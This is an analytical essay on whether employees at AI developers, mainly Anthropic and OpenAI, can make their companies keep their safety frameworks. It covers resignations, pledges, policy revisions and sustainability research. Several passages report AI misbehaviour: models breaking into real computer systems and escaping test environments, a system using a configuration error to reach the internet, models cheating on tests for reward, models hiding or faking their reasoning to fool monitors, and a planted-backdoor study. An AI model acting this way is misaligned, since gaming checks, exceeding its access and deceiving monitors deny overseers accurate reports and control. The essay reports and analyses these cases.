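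Employees also learned of the change before outsiders did. Thomas recalls that early discussions of something like the new policy were widely accessible to staff from January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced it. Anyone who followed those discussions and still cited the old promise to outsiders was vouching for something the company might soon drop. Some employees do warn people not to rely on their opinions. Hubinger once wrote that he thought Anthropic was very good but that he worked there, "so take that as you will".

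### Staying because a rival would be worse

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He had previously worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

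Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In the fuller text in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about systems that design their own more capable successors.

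Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also responded to Coxon, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Anthropic's leaders argue more positively for staying in the race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Jared Kaplan says that if others go ahead, Anthropic would lose its relevance by stopping, without making anyone safer. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone today would look deluded and probably help its rivals raise money and recruit.

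An individual can make a similar argument about a job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. If someone in that kind of job resigns, the company still releases the model, and their replacement may care less about how it behaves.

Even if this reasoning is correct, it can protect an empty policy, because it leads employees to compare the company with its rivals instead of its own framework. Suppose a developer does 30 percent of what its framework requires, and its closest rival does 20 percent of the same things. An employee who compares the two companies sees the developer as worth defending, even though it ignores most of its promises. In Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, the leaders can keep this employee while conceding little, because she expects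 little from leaving.

She will also find it hard to object when managers weaken a safeguard to keep up with competitors, because that is also her reason for staying. Kaplan gave the same reason for the 2026 revision.

The argument for staying is weaker for a group than for one person, because a company cannot easily replace a whole testing team. But each member who considers only their own replacement still has a reason to stay. Staff at several companies can also make the argument at the same time because each group believes its own employer is the most careful, though at most one group can be right.

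Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls the case for racing unfalsifiable and asks why an explosion in machine intelligence would be safer if it started at Anthropic. Employees could make their own versions of the case easier to test. An evaluator, for example, could write down in advance what would make her resign, such as a launch with unfinished biology tests, and give the list to a colleague. If those things happened and she stayed anyway, both of them would learn something about her reasons for staying. Money may be one of those reasons, but perhaps not the main one. In the forum discussion *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, an Anthropic employee lists a social circle, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know as sources of bias, and thinks equity accounts for only a tiny fraction of it.

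Hubinger's case shows that people who stay can still speak frankly. A company that wanted its safety staff to keep up a façade would not want its head of alignment research to announce that it had no plan. But he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its framework, and his belief that it is trying its best may reassure people as much as the rest of his statement alarms them. His statement is good evidence that an Anthropic employee can express severe doubts about the whole enterprise but, as at OpenAI, it is much weaker evidence that one could report a skipped test.

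### Good safety work that changes no decision

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake. A developer could employ excellent researchers, run every test in its framework and still launch the same models on the same dates as a developer without a framework. This would be means–ends decoupling, and it could be stable because the researchers would have interesting work, good colleagues and no broken rule to complain about.

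Anthropic has a team whose job includes finding the company's mistakes. In *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger asked readers what Anthropic should do differently. One reader praised the team's research but doubted that it would challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. The reader cited *Sleeper Agents*, a study in which standard safety training failed to remove hidden bad behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. Anthropic was already investing in other methods, so the result gave it little reason to change course. A more demanding test raised in the discussion was strong evidence that Anthropic's models were scheming against it. Anthropic acts as though this is quite unlikely, so such evidence might force it to change its approach substantially.

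A strict policy can put pressure on the people who run the tests. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not have met the old policy's requirements for its most capable future models in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. He says this distorted the company's assessment of risk, because finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have had such drastic consequences. Testers in that position might give the model the benefit of the doubt every time without falsifying a result, so the policy would never take effect.

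Comparing what the company planned before it saw the safety findings with what it did afterwards would help distinguish real influence from decoupling. Suppose testers recommend delaying 8 of 20 launches. If managers postpone six of those eight and hardly any of the others, the testers probably have influence. If all eight go ahead on schedule, the testers have none, however good their tests are. If the testers never recommend a delay, the models may be safe, engineers may have fixed the problems beforehand, or the testers may have learned not to recommend delays.

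Karnofsky describes an influence that would not show up in launch dates. Anthropic published a report explaining how its filters against chemical and biological weapons met its standard. When someone later proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. A policy could plausibly affect decisions this way, though Karnofsky helped write the report and may overrate its influence.

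Outsiders mostly have to judge by what a company gives up. In October 2026, Amodei answered the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints both lists. Calvin's included computing deals worth $500bn and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei pointed to biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and to Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had in February but held back from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were in place.

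The Mythos delay is the more useful example because it concerned a particular launch, and Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months because of it. The delay suggests that safety considerations changed a decision. But thezvi thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the cases on Amodei's list, and a chief executive who worried about hacking might have held the model back even without any safety staff. The launch plan from before the tests would help settle this, and employees are more likely than outsiders to have seen it.

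### When staff power favours the chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving more effectively than any AI staff had before, to get Sam Altman reinstated as CEO. The board had dismissed him on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Tuesday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days, with a mostly new board.

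Many of the signatories were loyal to Altman, who had led the company through its sudden success. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86bn, about three times its value earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered to hire them and match their pay, but that was a poor substitute for a nearly complete share sale.

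Others may have signed because their colleagues did. That December, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few really wanted to work for Microsoft. The number of signatures grew from about 500 to more than 700 in about a day. By the end, anyone who refused was in a conspicuous minority and might soon be working for Altman again.

Finally, many employees distrusted the board, which had barely explained why it dismissed Altman. They wrote in the letter that the directors were not competent to oversee the company and had told its leaders that destroying it could be "consistent with the mission". Distrust best explains why some of the people most worried about safety opposed the board. Jan Leike, who left over safety concerns six months later, publicly called on the board to resign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then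 signed the letter, so simple loyalty cannot explain his signature. The four motives overlap, and the number of signatures does not show how many employees had each one.

The employees did not knowingly choose an empty safety policy either. OpenAI had not yet published its framework, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not dismissed him over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, employees reinstated an executive who had made it harder to check the company's safety practice, and most of them could not have known, because the board had not told them.

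The letter matters for safety frameworks because enforcing one could provoke the same reaction. The earlier condition for when an empty policy pays includes departures only as a cost of the empty policy. Suppose ten people would leave if a developer ignored its framework, but forty would leave if it obeyed the framework and paused for six months, because they want to keep building or fear for the value of their shares. At $5m per departure, ignoring the framework would cost $50m and obeying it $200m. The developer would then have a reason to keep its policy empty to retain staff.

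A board that wanted to enforce a framework could reduce that downside by explaining its reasons to employees before it acted. OpenAI's directors did not explain theirs in detail until after they had lost.

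## Has employee pressure changed what AI developers do?

An AI developer can become more cautious soon after its employees complain, even if the complaints made no difference. Suppose an evaluator objects to a launch on Monday, hackers break into the company on Tuesday, and managers postpone the launch on Wednesday. The evaluator may have persuaded the managers, but the break-in would probably have delayed the launch anyway.

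Before crediting employees with a change, we should check that staff acted, that the company's conduct then changed, and that no other cause explains the change equally well. Conduct means what the company trains, tests, releases and spends money on. A speech or a new committee counts only if decisions about these things change too. A case that meets all three conditions is strong evidence of staff influence. The pressure failed if conduct stayed the same, and staff influence is only possible if another cause explains the change equally well.

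OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms in May 2024 passes this test, because a departing employee refused to sign, the press found out, and the company backed down within days. But those terms concerned how OpenAI treated its staff, and cases about safety policy are harder to judge.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI also invited machine learning experts to apply to join the team, so the pledge probably helped with recruitment as well.

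Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team meant to receive this computing power never got anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly allocation. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

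The wording of OpenAI's pledge made a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant an equal amount each year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. A researcher who complained in early 2024 could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the four years ran until mid-2027. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips and had a million two years later, it could keep its promise with 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of the new total.

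Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. But the approach they described put much more weight on testing models already in development than on the team's original purpose, theoretical methods for controlling future models.

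People close to the team had presumably known about the refused requests for months. The public learned the details only after the team's leaders had left, and even then Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested shares. So until May 2024, the staff's knowledge of the shortfall had few public consequences for OpenAI.

The departures may also have weakened the employees who remained. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win it more compute. He had not worked at OpenAI since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and five sources said the compute shortage got worse after that. Hirschman feared this would happen when the people best able to object leave. But another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, so perhaps even Sutskever had never had enough influence. In his parting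 message, which Goldman (2024) quotes, Leike told OpenAI's employees that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, and that he was counting on them.

Less than two weeks after Leike's criticism, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when the board gave it authority to delay launches. The resignations may have helped prompt the committee's creation, but OpenAI had other reasons to look more responsible that May. The scandal over its exit terms had just broken, the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice, and it had begun to train its next major model.

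In July, five senators also asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20 percent pledge, in a letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office that cites press reports on the resignations. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* describes the letter as a response to media reports, some of which came from former employees. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but Altman then said the promise covered safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute, but it had promised the compute specifically to controlling superintelligence and had treated the safety of products such as ChatGPT as additional work. Under Altman's description, OpenAI could also count compute spent on product safety towards the 20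 percent.

As far as outsiders can tell, the pressure over compute failed. The team stopped being a separate unit, and OpenAI did not tell the senators how much it had spent. Staff pressure may have led to the committee. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Departures on this scale must have hurt OpenAI somewhat, but evidently not enough to make it restore the team.

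### Anthropic's rewritten promise

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, along with other commitments, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause, with an escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Protection of model weights against theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
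| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap |
| If a competitor has better safeguards | | Anthropic must try to match them if the cost is comparable |

Drake Thomas said staff had more than a year's notice of the change. Evan Hubinger publicly defended the new version of the policy. He said the original was always meant to lead to regulation, and that because regulation had become extremely unlikely, it made sense to rely on openness about risks instead.

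Nobody is known to have resigned over the revision. On 16 February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in the previous week. Anthropic staff knew about the discussions, so someone could have left over the revision before it appeared, but the timing alone is poor evidence that anyone did.

The obvious reading is that employees failed to hold Anthropic to its most demanding promise. They had told friends and critics that the promise was real, but they stayed when the company dropped it. Some presumably agreed that a pause by one company would achieve little. Others may have minded a great deal but been unwilling to give up their shares. In either case, a developer that wants to know how far it can go would learn that it can withdraw a central safety commitment without losing many employees.

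Anthropic's decision to drop its promise can be read more favourably in light of the three choices that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, arguing each time that its new model added little to the danger from competitors. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of a company's constraints to a commitment that it won't follow.

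Employees may have made it uncomfortable for Anthropic to rely on the escape clause. Hundreds of them would have seen the company find a new reason to continue with each model, and some would have had to write those reasons down. An outside investor might have noticed only that the policy still promised a pause. If so, employees made it harder for Anthropic to keep a promise in its policy that it would not honor, but they did not get the company to honor a commitment to pause.

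Some evidence suggests that employees push Anthropic to be open about changes to its safety policy. The company debated its new policy internally for a year, and Holden Karnofsky published a long defence of it. The policy also gives many employees the unredacted risk reports, which a company trying to hide information from its staff would avoid. But many of the same employees worked there in May 2025, when Anthropic relaxed its security standard and called the change minor. If their presence reliably forced the company to be open, it would probably have explained that change more fully too. Perhaps fewer employees cared about it.

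Other causes could explain the openness. Outsiders compare each version of the policy with the last, so Anthropic couldn't have removed the pause unnoticed. Karnofsky, who led the revision, had long held the views behind it. California's AI law had recently made it riskier to break a published framework, but the law probably explains little, because Anthropic had published a separate framework to meet its legal duties.

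So the pressure failed to preserve the pause, but it may have made the company more candid about giving it up. Early drafts could strengthen the case that it did. For example, if the first draft kept the risk reports from most employees and a later one gave them access after staff complained, the staff would deserve much of the credit.

Anthropic's candour may have made things harder for employees elsewhere. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and Williams and Freund worry that some will treat the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. If a researcher at one of those companies points out that even Anthropic once promised to pause, her managers can now reply that Anthropic looked at the question carefully and changed its mind.

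### The letter and the resignations of 2026

In the second half of 2026, employees and companies often acted within days of each other.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of several developers | 1,386 people signed "Pacing the Frontier" |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both paused some evaluations after their models had broken into real computer systems |
| August | OpenAI | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
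| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Announced his resignation |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Called for slower progress |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | David Robinson, OpenAI | Resigned |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Described its pauses and new safety requirements |
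| 24 November | Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | Axios reported their doubts about unreleased models |

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the American government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). This is a more modest request than slowing AI down, which is how people sometimes describe the petition's aim. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories did not want a pause, but wanted the ability to have one if it became necessary.

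Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter. Employees took little risk by signing a letter that leaders of both companies supported, so a signature is weak evidence that someone would oppose their employer. The letter also asked the companies for nothing they could refuse. It is therefore not a case of pressure on developers, since no change in their conduct would have counted as giving in.

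The letter may still have helped employees find others who share their concerns. A researcher who privately worries about the pace of AI development doesn't know how many of her colleagues agree. The letter shows her more than a thousand names, some of them perhaps on her own team, so she knows whom to ask first if she later wants to object to a particular launch.

Coxon demanded more of the companies when he resigned, accusing them of racing each other towards systems that could kill people. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

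Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models, but that this did not mean halting training, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which mocks the employees' fears. Hubinger agreed the same day and said development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

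Amodei had probably begun forming his position before Coxon quit, since a chief executive would likely need more than four days to settle and write out a view on the future of his industry. He had already signed the July letter, and Anthropic had said shortly before the resignation that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Both companies had by then dealt with models that escaped their test environments. The resignation could have affected when Amodei published, and perhaps how strongly he worded his position, but an effect on Anthropic's conduct is only a possibility.

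Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more informative about the safety framework. The Indian Express reports that he worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He would have been unusually likely to notice if OpenAI had skipped tests the framework required.

Robinson's published criticism, in an essay for the Atlantic, was broader. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thinks it needs to. OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. A company could complete every test in its framework and still be careless by that standard, which would be means–ends decoupling. In that case, Robinson, a co-author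 of the policy, would have concluded that following it was not enough.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both, but before Robinson resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused either. If he argued for them internally beforehand, he may have had more influence as an employee than as a critic.

### Why OpenAI stopped training

The pauses and the shelved model are real, expensive changes in conduct. They come closer than anything else in the record to what safety-minded employees want from a framework.

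Security incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's September pause. According to Infobae, the pause began after an internal system had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the July attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's announcement came twelve days before the pause, but he had left a different company. An executive who didn't care what staff thought could easily have ordered the same pause.

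Employees may still have affected how OpenAI responded to the incident. The company could have corrected the configuration in an afternoon and restarted, but it stopped for eleven days. Employees may have argued for a longer pause or simply been willing to accept one. OpenAI's board had learned in November 2023 what happens when employees oppose a decision, and a workforce that included hundreds of signatories to a letter about the pace of AI would probably resent a pause less. The strict test misses this kind of influence because it is limited to a single best explanation. A pause may need both an incident and a staff prepared to tolerate it.

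The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence that employee pressure matters. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI delayed the model because developers needed more time to bring it up to the company's internal safety standards. Employees run the tests and interpret the results, so they must have contributed to that judgement. But reporting a bad result is part of a tester's job. If managers act on the report because they agree with it, the company's safety process is working without anyone having to threaten anything. The delay is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's standards affected a decision, but staff pressure is only a possible reason for it.

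Politicians also influenced AI companies. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies, who promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself, whatever its staff think.

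Investors could push for or against a pause. They expect models to keep improving, and a delay can lose customers to a competitor, as Inc. Russia notes. But OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in by one of its models would have looked bad to potential buyers, so an eleven-day pause may have seemed less damaging.

Executives may also act on their own beliefs. On 22 November, Pachocki published an essay calling for industry-wide limits beyond which companies would need to understand their models better before continuing. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. Pachocki works with researchers every day, and some of them have presumably changed his mind. But persuading executives is different from making them fear that employees will leave over an empty policy. Executives who have been persuaded will follow a safety framework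 even if no employee would ever leave, while those who only fear losing employees will follow it only as long as those employees are hard to replace.

Anthropic's record raises the same difficulty. The company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. It presents the delay as its own decision. An employee may have refused to start training until the security was ready, or an executive may have thought of the delay first.

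### Employees who doubt the models can be released

More than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models.

The employees were worried about two problems with training. First, developers reward a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, even if this means getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but some advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or produced false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious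 the risks were.

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. They also discussed a third option, keeping future models for internal use. This disagreement weakens their position because a company can accept the demand that is easiest to meet. If it cancelled a public release but kept using the model to build the next one, it would satisfy employees who fear that customers will misuse the model. It would do little for those who fear losing control of the model, which would still be running on the company's own computers. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

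It is too early to judge the report's effect. Neither company had announced by then that it would stop releasing models. Both pointed to steps they had already taken, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The disclosure drew a quick reaction in Washington. Greg Casar, who had led the Democrats' letter about the dismissals at OpenAI, said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

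Anthropic's shares also fell below their initial public offering price for the first time that morning, in premarket trading. One morning's trading can't show that investors were reacting to the staff. But if investors come to treat employees' warnings as bad news about a company, each disclosure will cost developers more than it did when they were private.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the employees were right, because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret. Axios had enough sources that they were unlikely to be a few isolated malcontents, but the number doesn't show what share of the staff agreed with them. Two dozen people would be a large part of a safety team but a tiny part of either company.

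### Do companies fear losing their staff's good opinion?

Wiblin thinks they do. He calls the record of people holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort involved. He credits this partly to that fear and partly to the many people at the companies who want to do the right thing. Their good intentions could produce good conduct without any fear, so to find out whether fear matters, we need cases in which executives wanted something that employees opposed.

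Anthropic's draft federal AI bill might be a safety policy in name only. The company had been circulating it privately, which made it hard for employees or outsiders to object. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. Even if it won, the order to halt training would expire after 45 days.

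When the draft became public, critics attacked it fiercely. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin urged employees to keep objecting. Public pressure seems to have worked, but it is unclear how much employees contributed, because outsiders were also objecting loudly. The planned change also looks small. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether kill switches exist, but not to let them stop a dangerous model.

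The case also suggests that a company that fears its employees' disapproval may tell them less. Anthropic would have faced the same objections months earlier if it had shown the draft to all its staff, but it avoided them until somebody leaked the text. A safety framework is harder to hide because the company has to publish it, but managers can still restrict the test results or launch discussions to a small group.

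Other evidence counts against Wiblin more directly. OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, although the team's leaders were among the best-known researchers in the field. In October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers without publicly explaining why. A company very afraid of looking bad to its safety staff would have found both decisions difficult. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right that executives are out of touch, those executives can't be paying much attention to their staff's concerns.

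Still, this fear can influence companies even if it doesn't always change their decisions. OpenAI's research leaders answered the dismissed researchers within a day and endorsed most of their recommendations. Anthropic argued for its new policy at length. Companies usually make this much effort to keep people's good opinion only when they value it. Wiblin is probably right that executives worry about losing it, but the record gives little reason to think that this worry is strong enough to determine expensive decisions.

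### The objections nobody hears about

Nearly all the cases on record involve a resignation, a dismissal, a leak or an open letter. An employee who persuades her manager to delay a launch has no reason to do any of these things, and the manager has no reason to announce that the original plan was unsafe. If the company mentions the delay later, it will probably credit its own good judgement.

Employee pressure can fail just as quietly. An engineer might raise a problem, hear that it's too late to change anything, and go back to work, perhaps because he is waiting for his shares to vest or thinks his replacement would be worse. Another engineer might see the same problem and say nothing because she remembers what happened to him. Outsiders won't hear about either case unless something goes badly wrong.

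So we can't infer from the public cases how often employees succeed. Suppose staff at one company raise 100 serious safety objections in a year. Managers quietly accept 40 and quietly reject 50. The other 10 become public, and the company gives way on one of them. At a second company, staff also raise 100 serious objections, but managers quietly accept only 2 and quietly reject 88. Again 10 become public, and the company gives way on one. Outsiders see employees win one time in ten at both companies, although employees actually won 41 times out of 100 at the first and 3 times out of 100 at the second.

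Public cases are also unrepresentative. People mostly go public after an internal objection has failed, so these are the disputes in which managers were least willing to compromise. This makes employees look less influential than they are. But the people who go public are often senior, well known or rich enough to take the risk, and managers may have listened to them more carefully than to a junior tester, which could have the opposite effect.

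Karnofsky's account of colleagues who resisted weakening a filter is a rare description of employee pressure working out of public view, but he helped write the policy he was praising. Outside assessors could collect better evidence. METR's staff at Anthropic could pick 20 launches or training runs at random, ask who had objected to each, and compare the original plan with what happened. They would need to ask the people who objected as well as the managers, since a manager may remember an objection as a suggestion he had already considered. The company could publish the totals without revealing anything about its models or naming anyone who objected.

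## Are empty AI safety frameworks costlier to keep than empty sustainability policies?

A corporate sustainability policy typically promises to cut emissions, reduce waste or buy from responsible suppliers. Researchers have long studied how employees respond to such promises, mostly by looking at how much pay people ask for and whether they leave. The results give a rough idea of how much employees can cost a company whose policy is empty, although none of the studies below covers an AI developer.

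### What people give up for a responsible employer

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments on people who thought they were applying for ordinary online work. In the first, a fictitious company recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small tasks. While they waited to hear whether they were eligible for a one-minute job, 342 workers read about the company's charitable giving and 92 did not. All of them then stated the lowest pay they would accept, up to 30 cents, knowing they would lose the job if they asked for more than the company later offered.

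Those who had read about the giving asked for about 12 percent less, a difference that was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded much more strongly. They asked for about 7 cents more than other workers without the message, but gave up about 6 cents of that premium when they had read it.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data entry jobs on the freelancing site Elance. The 79 applicants who bid asked for an average of $131 if they had seen no message, and $73 if the start-up had told them that it wanted to benefit the community and the environment. That is 44 percent less, but a few very high bids in the no-message group account for much of the difference. Without the highest and lowest 2 percent of bids, and allowing for differences between the applicants, the gap was about $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may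 have affected the bids too.

The start-up had only told applicants what kind of company it hoped to be. An empty policy can therefore lower salaries as much as a substantive one until somebody finds out that it is empty. If 200 safety-minded employees each accepted 12 percent less than a market salary of $500,000, their employer would save $12m a year, and would risk losing that saving once they stopped believing the policy. The 12 percent is little more than a placeholder, because it comes from a one-minute job, which is very different from a research career.

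Burbano also found that workers asked for less pay if they took the charitable giving as a sign that the company would treat them well. This is only a correlation, but if AI staff reason the same way, a broken safety promise could worry even employees who have no interest in safety, since a company that breaks one promise may break others, such as those about employees' shares.

### Who stays

Carnahan, Kryscynski and Olson (2017), in *When does corporate social responsibility reduce employee turnover*, followed the careers of lawyers at large American firms. Firms that did more for society lost moderately fewer lawyers to start-up law firms and to other occupations, moves that people often make in search of more meaningful work. But they lost more lawyers to established law firms, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps free work for poor clients gives young lawyers courtroom experience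 that other firms want. Similarly, a good safety programme at an AI developer could train people whom rivals want to hire.

The benefit was much larger after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lawyers born in New York City were 30 percent more likely than their colleagues to leave, according to the Public Affairs Council's *Corporate Responsibility Benefits Continue to Build*, but the difference was much smaller at firms that invested more in free legal work. The attacks seem to have made people ask whether their jobs were worth doing, and lawyers at those firms had more reason to think they were. An AI developer's staff might ask the same question after one of its models breaks into another company's systems. A safety framework they believe in could persuade some of them to stay, so a company with an empty one would lack that benefit when it most needed it.

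Other studies find that responsible conduct helps to retain staff. *Corporate Social Initiatives and Employee Retention* (2015) used data on about 10,000 employees of a global consulting firm and found that those who took part in its social projects were more likely to stay. People who volunteer for such projects may already like their employer more, but a field experiment by Portocarrero and Burbano (2023), *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover*, found that a single day of socially useful work reduced departures among new hires almost a year later. Flammer and Kacperczyk report that social responsibility makes knowledge workers less likely to join rivals, and less likely to pass on what they know if they do. Protecting that knowledge might matter more to an AI developer than keeping the employees.

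All of this evidence measures what a company gains when employees believe in its policy. The company could lose less than it gained when they discover that the policy is empty, because leaving a job takes more effort than accepting one, or it could lose more, because people resent being misled.

### When staff think their employer is a hypocrite

*Scrooge Posing as Mother Teresa* (Scheidler and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring this loss. It draws on a survey of 3,410 employees in Germany, who rated how well their employer treated outsiders, for instance by giving to good causes, and how well it treated its own staff. Employees were more likely to call their employer hypocritical if they rated its treatment of outsiders higher than its treatment of staff. Those who called it hypocritical were more exhausted and had thought about quitting more often. But the link from the gap in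 ratings, through perceived hypocrisy, to thoughts of quitting was tiny. A gap one standard deviation wider predicted an increase of about 0.03 standard deviations in such thoughts.

A second study looked at actual departures, using 1,902 yearly observations of 623 companies in 50 countries. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with staff turnover about 2.2 percentage points higher the following year, compared with an average of 11.4 percent. That would be a substantial increase, but the correlation without control variables implies only about 0.6 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis.

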